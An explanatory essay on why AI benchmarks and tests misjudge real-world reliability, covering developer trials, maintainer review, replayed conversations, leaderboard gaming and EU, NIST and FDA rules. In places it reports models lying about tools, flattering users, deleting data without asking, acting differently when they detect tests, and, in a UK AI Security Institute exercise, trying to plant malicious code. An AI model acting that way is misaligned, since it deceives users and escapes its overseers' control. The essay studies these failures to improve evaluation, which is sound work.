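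Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts a 38% reduction, so their forecasts were even less accurate than the developers'.

This trial measured time rather than failures, but unreliable output was probably one cause of the delay. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, reviewing or cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of developers' time on AI tasks.

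The developers' choices matter as much as the AI's mistakes. When the AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it, so a developer who knew exactly where it helped should have been at least as fast with it as without it. The developers estimated how long tasks would take reasonably well but misjudged the effect of AI, and using it for weeks hardly changed their minds. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare.

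Some developers may also have knowingly given up speed, since several said working with AI took less effort. Others said the experiment led them to use AI more than usual, but they slowed down about as much as the rest.

The setting was also unusual. The developers worked on large, old projects, averaging more than a million lines of code, that they knew thoroughly. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say that people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might save a lot of time.

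Experiments with tasks chosen by researchers had given more favourable results. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers had to write a very basic web server that passed visible tests, and AI made them 56% faster. This task is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the AI's training data. The choice of cases may explain much of the difference between the two results, though the developers and the AI tools also differed.

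### Tasks that people won't do without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable because the developers had become selective about the tasks they submitted. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand, in case he was assigned to do them by hand. Other people declined to join the study, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

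Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves no time on 70 of them and 60% of the time on the other 30, so it saves 18% overall. If she withholds those 30 tasks from the trial, the trial will show no time savings.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low. That is plausible, but it assumes that the developers could recognise the tasks on which AI would help most. The first trial showed only that they misjudged AI's average effect, so they might still have been right about which tasks suited it better.

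AI also changes which tasks people take on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more valuable their work was with AI, which it distinguished from how much faster they worked. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data that she would never have made by hand. Comparing the time she spent with the time it would have taken by hand would suggest a large saving, even though she wouldn't have done the task without AI.

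Another way to stop people from withholding tasks is to give everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a language model. The researchers randomly assigned them Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

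This pilot compared two models but did not measure how people do without AI. The researchers again chose the case. The 1.8 figure describes only one program, so a team that mostly works on other problems would have to guess how similar those problems are.

### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks usually count a program as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. The maintainers of a project, who decide which changes to accept, also want readable code, documentation and new tests, and they don't want a change to break anything else. A benchmark score may therefore overstate an AI system's usefulness to them because the benchmark's tasks are unlike theirs, because work they would reject can pass its tests, or both.

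METR's *Research Update* (2025) allows a rough comparison of these effects. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first developer trial. They ran the original human programmers' tests on its code, then read 15 of its attempts to see whether the project could use them without further work.

| Tasks | What counts as success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate |
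|---|---|---|
| METR's own test tasks that take people about an hour | Passing automatic checks | About 50% |
| Real tasks from two projects, averaging 1.3 hours | Passing the programmers' tests | 38% |
| 15 attempts at those real tasks | Usable without further work | 0% |

The success rate was about 12 points lower on real tasks. But the 38% success rate on those tasks has a margin of error of 19 points, and they took people slightly longer, so the change of tasks may have had no effect. The stricter standard seems to matter more. All four reviewed attempts that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

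The 0% is also uncertain because the sample is so small. By the method engineers use for systems that haven't failed, 15 attempts without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. Only four attempts passed the tests, and for attempts like these the limit is about 53%.

An attempt that fails this standard can still be useful. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed the tests but failed this standard, about a third of the time the original programmers took over a typical task. "Usable without further work" is too strict a criterion for a developer who always expects to edit the AI's code, but a company that wants to accept code without anyone reading it needs that criterion.

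A larger review by METR (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only who judged the work. Four maintainers from three projects read 296 changes that AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. They also read 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

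The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, even though all of them had been accepted the first time. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After that correction, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the automatic tests and that maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after the correction. The correction is reasonable if maintainers reject good code equally often regardless of who wrote it. The corrected figure may be too low if the maintainers recognised some of the human changes, which METR acknowledges is possible.

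Stricter standards explain only part of the difference. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which the benchmark wasn't designed to measure, but they rejected others because the code didn't solve the problem even though it had passed the tests. In those cases the benchmark's failure criterion was adequate but its oracle was wrong. Developers could fix that by writing better tests, but the benchmark won't measure style unless its designers decide that style counts.

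METR found little sign that the tests were rejecting acceptable code. The maintainers also read some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable code for only one task.

### One attempt, older models

The models in METR's review had a single attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The three projects also had high standards, whereas someone writing a program for her own use may not care about its style.

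The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and Anthropic has since released better ones. It is unclear whether newer models have widened or narrowed the gap between the maintainers' scores and the automatic scores. Across the five models tested, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. When METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too large to show a trend in either direction.

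A much larger study suggests that review is still a problem when companies use AI agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but output didn't rise by as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

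That supports Zhao's warning that the accuracy of a model's responses can't establish the reliability of a process that includes human review. But the study isn't a randomised trial, and firms may have been changing other things when they adopted agents. Reviewers may also ask for more revisions because agents let developers attempt harder changes, so the review record would reflect the change in the mix of work as well as the quality of the code.

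## Test cases taken from records of real use

A company that runs a chatbot already has a record of what people ask it. The makers of the symptom assistant could keep the messages parents sent last month and test the next version on them. They wouldn't have to guess what parents type or pay volunteers to make up cases.

### What people ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted ChatGPT messages by topic. It applied automatic classifiers to about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the research summaries at Empirical Economics of AI. By the end of that period, 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% sought information and 24% asked for help with writing. Only 4.2% were about programming. These shares come from the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT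 Use*.

Claude's users are different. In 2025, Anthropic found that coding made up 36% of the sample for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The two companies define their categories differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The mix of uses also changes quickly. Writing's share of ChatGPT messages had fallen from 36%, and the share seeking information had risen from 14%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% in a year. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations often enough to follow Claude's use by the hour, and labels what each one produced.

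These categories are too broad to serve as an operational profile. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring, which accounts for about a tenth of all ChatGPT messages, but a chatbot is unlikely to be equally reliable at teaching algebra and at answering questions about rashes. A fixed list of topics can also hide local needs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, covers 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When the researchers derived topics from the conversations, they found needs such as religion, translation and earning money online, which a standard list had put under generic categories.

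That sample contains less information than its size suggests, because each person contributed about 160 conversations. If the correlation between one person's conversations were 0.1, the whole sample would be equivalent to only about 12,000 independent conversations.

### How benchmarks differ from use

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared the questions in climate benchmarks with those that people ask chatbots. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want knowledge they can apply and structured explanations. The questions people asked each other on Reddit were very similar to those they asked chatbots, so a developer without chatbot logs could start with forum questions.

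*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) found a similar mismatch across everyday uses of AI. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and both benchmarks and public collections of prompts overrepresent software developers' work.

The size and direction of the mismatch depend on whose use we compare. Coding made up 14.9% of the tasks in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' combined test of language models. That is about three and a half times the share of programming in ChatGPT messages, but less than half the share of coding in Anthropic's sample.

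### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI turns its records into tests. The method has five steps:

1. Software removes account details and other identifying information from recent conversations.
2. The developers pick user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
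3. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting made to resemble the live service.
4. An automatic audit looks for new kinds of failure. Another language model then grades every reply for each known kind, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the developers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results.

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and business customers on its Enterprise plan. The forecast therefore wouldn't cover a conversation in which a parent uploaded a photograph of a rash.

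The test also stops after one reply. If a new version of the symptom assistant asked whether the child had a fever, nobody would be there to answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating longer exchanges, but in early experiments this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

Replayed conversations also don't look like tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

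### How often the answers are wrong

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, gives factual error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checked the claims in each answer. We can compare these rates with results on the constructed tests LongFact and FActScore using two of the card's charts, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. LongFact uses questions that a language model wrote about concepts and objects, and FActScore uses requests for biographies of notable people. The table shows the percentage of factual claims that were wrong.

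| Model, with web browsing | Prompts like real use | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking, made at least four times as many errors on realistic prompts as on the constructed tests. The constructed tests also exaggerated its improvement over o3, showing 82% to 84% fewer errors, compared with 65% fewer on realistic prompts. OpenAI described the marking differently for the two sets of prompts, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole gap.

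Another constructed test errs in the opposite direction. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers 40% of the time without web access. A developer estimating how often ChatGPT misinforms people could therefore have got very different answers depending on the benchmark.

Constructed tests can mislead about which model is better. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives o3 error rates of 5.9% and 7.9% on the two parts of LongFact, while the older GPT-4o has about 1% on each. On realistic prompts, the two models had nearly the same error rate, at 12.7% and 12.9%. But both models could browse the web in that comparison, which may have helped o3 more.

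The realistic figures depend on the grader, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it only 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader was usually more accurate at identifying errors. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with a 4.5% error rate. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than either model's rate, if the grader makes similar mistakes about both models.

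Later figures for the same model show how much the results depend on how they are measured. In its report on the GPT-5.2 system card, the news site AIgazine put GPT-5 Thinking's errors at 1.1% of claims, down from the original 4.5%. Yet the share of its responses with a major error had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone can't easily explain both shifts. The prompts, the grader or both had probably changed, so readers can't track progress by comparing figures from successive cards.

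### When the test cases are old mistakes

For the main factual test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced representative prompts with conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher on these cases than in ordinary use. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

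Test cases collected from an old model's failures can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose the two models are equally reliable, each failing on 10% of cases, and their failures are unrelated. If testers run both models on the cases the old one failed, the old model will fail every time and the new one only 10% of the time. Astra's test draws on errors by several earlier models, so the effect is probably weaker there, but its size is unknown. Users also report only the errors they notice.

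Results on difficult cases are sometimes a good guide to real use. GPT-5's developers tested for an earlier problem, flattery of the user, with a fixed set of messages that might provoke it. The flattery score for gpt-5-main was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials on live traffic, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The difficult messages gave a good idea of how much flattery would fall, though they couldn't show how common it was.

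### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues checked whether replayed conversations could do better. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4, then measured them in real use. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. These are two of the better forecasts and the two with the largest shortfalls in the scoring, as failures per 100,000 replies:

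| Kind of failure | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content about violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. The rate of fabricated facts was forecast to halve, but it rose by a fifth.

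Overall, the replay method predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well as assuming they would match the previous model's. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates changed, beating that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The researchers also compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts. Across three model releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least that factor in 13 cases. Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores on them couldn't show a change.

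A forecast can fail because users start asking different things, or because the test setting differs from the live service. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *r*<sub>old</sub> the new model's rate when it replays conversations from the old model's users, and *r*<sub>new</sub> its rate when it replays conversations from its own. Then

$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}$$

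The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in cases, and the second the effect of the setting. Williams and colleagues found that the setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Conversations from a few months earlier were therefore fairly good test cases, at least when the models were as similar as these. The developers had difficulty reproducing everything around the conversations.

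Replaying recorded tasks is harder for agents, because their results depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an untested agent repeat past work on live systems is risky, so OpenAI has another language model imitate the replies of the agent's tools. To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 34 replies for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

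The simulated runs were realistic, but not perfectly so. When a judge saw a real and a simulated run side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

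### A public substitute for private logs

Researchers outside the company can't repeat any of this, because they can't see the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

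The collection poorly represents current use. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. They replayed roughly 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in private records.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average for the three most recent models. For all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. If a forecast based on WildChat is 10 failures in 100,000 replies, the true number could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to choose between similar models. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared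 with 50% for guessing.

Estimates based on WildChat were least accurate for failures connected with agents, such as false claims to have finished a task. The errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures, because WildChat contains little agent work. Sheahan and Carroll could discover this only because they work at OpenAI and had the private records. An outsider using WildChat to test another company's model wouldn't know how far to trust the result.

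### Rankings by vote

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, gets its cases from users. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Because visitors can ask new questions every day, the test can keep up with new uses, and developers can't study a fixed list of questions in advance.

The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. On the usual scale, a model with score *R<sub>i</sub>* beats one with score *R<sub>j</sub>* with probability

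$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. This isn't a reliability figure. If both models give a parent bad advice, one of them may still win the vote. The visitor also applies her own failure criterion, and a parent who can't tell good medical advice from bad will vote for whichever reply sounds better.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests among 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

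A company that tests several versions of its system and publishes only the best score overstates the system's performance, as does one that advertises only the class of cases where its system looks best. If the versions are equally good and chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, and the highest of three about 8 points. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting each company to a few private versions, perhaps three at a time, and publishing every score.

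They also found that some companies learn much more than others about what visitors ask. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts. The gain in the live ranking could be smaller. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise warns that models can become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

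Several of the paper's researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. In November 2024 they complained to the site's operators that the site was showing Cohere's model too rarely. The next month the operators published a policy promising to treat models consistently, but Singh and colleagues say the differences continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and suspect that many of the problems grew out of a series of small concessions to large companies.

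Fairer rules would make the ranking more accurate for the site's visitors, but a hospital would still have to ask whether those visitors resemble its nurses.

### Who is missing from the logs

Even a company's complete logs contain nothing from people who never tried its system, and little from those who gave up on it. Suppose 1,000 parents each send the symptom assistant one message a month. It succeeds 90% of the time for the half with easier problems and 40% of the time for the half with harder ones, so its overall success rate is 65%. If everyone who gets a bad answer leaves, 450 parents with easier problems and 200 with harder ones will write the next month. The success rate in the logs will rise to about 75%, and a month later to about 82%, though the assistant has not changed.

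Anthropic (2026) has Claude judge its own success from anonymised transcripts. The trade outlet PPC Land reports that in a later sample of a million conversations, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. The difference remained after Anthropic allowed for the type of task, the model and the country. Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions, or the people Claude served badly may have stopped using it, and it is hard to distinguish these explanations using the logs.

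The remaining users also choose tasks they trust the current system to do. Vafa and colleagues' work suggests that people may bring new tasks to a more capable model, and those tasks won't appear in its predecessor's logs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

Most logs also lack a correct answer. If a parent types "my daughter has a rash" and leaves out the fever, the person grading the reply won't know about it and may pass advice that was wrong for that child. A hospital can eventually compare an alarm with what happened to the patient, but a chatbot company usually sees only that the conversation ended. The parent may have been satisfied, or she may have given up and called a doctor.

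### Why testers still need hard cases

Random samples from the logs contain very few of the worst failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so they could rule out only new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. In a service that answers 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 71,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies would happen 250 times a day, and a sample of a million replies would have less than a 10% chance of containing one.

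Testers can look for such failures by collecting the conversations most likely to produce them and reweighting the results, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions of their method. This approach can't help with dangers that never came up in the old conversations.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built test cases of that kind for Astra. It simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

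The 12% in the first group doesn't measure how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, where few people would ever create such a situation. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour. But the test revealed a danger before any user encountered it, and showed that changing the instructions greatly reduced it. OpenAI's 54,218 replayed coding tasks could have revealed the danger or the remedy only if one of OpenAI's staff had already put a model in much the same situation.

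## What laws and standards require the test cases to represent

OpenAI chose to test its models on recorded conversations and could stop. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require providers of some systems to test on representative cases and declare the accuracy they find. A provider is the company or other body that puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider largely decides what the cases must represent.

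### The provider describes the use

Under the Act's definitions, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Performance is the system's ability to achieve that purpose. The provider's description therefore affects both which cases count and what counts as a failure.

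Suppose the makers of the symptom assistant state that it is for nurses who have questioned the patient. They can test it on the nurse's mix of cases and declare an accuracy of 86.5%, leaving out the 65% accuracy for parents because use by parents is outside the stated purpose. But if their advertisements show a parent using the assistant, the intended purpose includes use by parents too, because sales material helps define that purpose along with the instructions.

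Buijsman objected to relying on designers' intentions because designers can intend too much or too little. Lawmakers still have a practical reason to rely on those intentions, since a company needs to know what authorities will expect before it sells a product.

The provider's description can also affect whether the testing rules apply. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include some product safety components and systems that decide university admissions. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a component has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, so a provider can't always avoid the rules by omitting safety from its description.

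### What the data must represent

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for test data, which appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also reflect the intended geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, to the extent that the purpose requires.

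A test set could match a clinic's patients by age, sex and country and still consist mostly of textbook cases. The word "behavioural" in Article 10 gives a regulator some grounds to object, since the way nurses describe patients is arguably part of the setting. But lawmakers didn't define "sufficiently", and Article 10 doesn't expressly require providers to weight cases by how often they occur in use.

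Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, along with the metrics they used. Providers can still choose the mix of test messages, which affects the result. If the assistant is for both nurses and parents, its overall accuracy is about 84% when nurses send nine in ten messages and about 67% when parents do.

Separate figures for nurses and parents would solve this. Article 13 requires the instructions to report performance, "when appropriate", for particular groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Read literally, that means groups of patients, so a provider might report results for children and adults but not for nurses and parents.

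The instructions must also mention any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which ought to include missing symptoms. This warning would help a nurse, who can notice when a description is incomplete. But the provider only has to make the instructions understandable to "deployers", a term that covers clinics and companies but not people using a system in their private lives.

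Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. Providers still choose the thresholds, but setting them in advance makes it harder to fit them to the results.

### Uses the provider did not intend

The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse needn't be malicious, and includes a parent using the nurses' assistant at home.

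Providers have to evaluate the risks of such misuse and enable human oversight that aims to reduce them, but the rules on test data and declared accuracy refer to the intended purpose. The assistant's makers would therefore have to consider what happens when a parent forgets to mention a fever, but might never have to publish the 65% figure.

Article 9 has another gap. It requires providers to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, but its step on adopting measures refers only to the risks of intended use. A regulator might well read the article as requiring measures against misuse too, since it also requires the overall remaining risk to be acceptable.

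Under Article 25, anyone, including a customer, who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company that uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot to screen job applicants, in a scenario where Microsoft's policy forbids this. A lawyer quoted in the article warns that companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

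Unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, it must then help the new provider, for example by giving it technical access for testing. A company that sells a general chatbot can therefore leave this testing to its customers by adding a sentence to its terms.

### Checking the figure after release

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs in actual use throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources, and to use that data to check that the system still complies. Providers and deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control, normally for at least six months.

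Suppose the clinic's nurses become busier and leave out more symptoms. Textbook cases fall to 30% of their messages, complete descriptions stay at 40%, and incomplete ones rise to 30%. The assistant's success rate drops from 86.5% to 77.5%, although the nurses are still using it for its stated purpose.

No article directly requires the provider to recalculate its accuracy in this situation. But the instructions must be correct and state the accuracy users can expect, so a provider who knew about the 77.5% could hardly keep declaring 86.5%.

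Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, data and accuracy rules for listed uses, such as university admissions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
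| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 72 is in a different chapter, so lawmakers did not postpone it. It probably has little effect so far, because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers would check those systems against. The European Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template. The Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements for medical devices and some other products where existing product law protects people equally well.

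Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their providers significantly change the design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A change in who uses a system isn't a change in its design, so a private clinic's assistant could stay exempt even if parents replaced nurses as its main users.

### NIST's draft on benchmarks

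The United States has no equivalent of these rules, but NIST is drafting voluntary guidance on testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version.

According to the Princeton University group's comment, NIST's draft asks evaluators to define their objective, choose benchmarks that meet it, and qualify the claims they make from the results. It also asks them to consider external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test. An evaluator who wanted to know how well the assistant serves parents would have to state that objective and then justify using a benchmark of textbook cases.

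But the evaluator also chooses the objective. Someone measuring medical knowledge can properly use textbook cases and report 91.25%, as long as they present the score as a measure of medical knowledge. The guidance could stop a company from presenting that score as the assistant's reliability for parents, but only if the company chose to follow it.

The Princeton group wants NIST to treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. It recommends benchmarks that support the kinds of tests the group ran, such as repeating and rewording tasks. It also wants evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were.

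The group wants evaluators to state whether a person will check the system's work, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. That disclosure would help with the nurse who catches half of the assistant's mistakes, although evaluators would still have to measure how many she catches.

These proposals would show more about how a system behaves on a benchmark's tasks, but they wouldn't make the tasks resemble anyone's use, because a textbook case run five times is still a textbook case. The group compares its approach to aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets before it enters service and pilots and others report incidents afterwards. A benchmark has no equivalent of those reports, which come from actual flights.

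### The FDA's questions

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, stated in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. These can provide a baseline, but they are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency listed reasons why performance may change after release, including new kinds of patient, different clinical practice and user behaviour.

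The agency asked companies, hospitals and others which measures they use in practice, and over what period. It asked how they combine expert review with automatic monitoring, and whether they rely on medical records, device logs or reports from patients. It also asked what leads them to examine a device more closely, how they respond when its performance falls, and how users' habits affect results. It was particularly interested in methods already working at scale in clinics.

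The FDA's request for public comment, which closed on 1 December 2025, was for discussion only, and the agency stated that it was neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency first considered a new regulatory route for algorithms that adapt, and has since moved towards detailed recommendations for a device's whole life, including continuous monitoring.

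### If the use changes, whose figure changes?

Suppose the clinic puts the nurses' assistant on its public website, and 30% of the messages now come from parents. If nothing else changes, the success rate falls from 86.5% to about 80%.

Under the AI Act, the answer depends mainly on whether parents are part of the intended purpose:

| What happens | Within the stated purpose? | Who has to act under the AI Act |
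|---|---|---|
| Nurses start leaving out more symptoms | Yes | The provider, whose declared accuracy is no longer correct |
| Parents use the assistant because the provider advertised it to them | Yes | The provider, which should have tested it for them before release |
| The clinic opens it to parents against the instructions | No | The clinic, which must follow the instructions |
| A company turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants | No | The company, which becomes the provider |

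When the clinic ignores the instructions, the Act puts more pressure on the clinic to change its use than on the provider to change the figure. Under Article 26, a deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data is representative in view of the intended purpose. This is the reverse of the engineers' approach, which changes the test cases to match the use. Expecting a clinic to change its use is reasonable, because it can take the assistant off its website, but parents have no such duty and may never see the instructions.

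Under NIST's draft, nobody would have to change a reported figure. An evaluator's figure of 86.5% for nurses would still be true of nurses, and the clinic would be wrong to apply it to parents. The FDA's request does not settle whether a figure would have to change, because the agency was asking others when a device needs another assessment.

### Testing every use

Providers can argue that they cannot test for every use, because people send too many kinds of message and find uses for a general chatbot that nobody predicted. If a provider were responsible for every use, it might refuse to sell a useful system or add so many warnings that nobody would read them. It would also be responsible for choices that only its customers can control.

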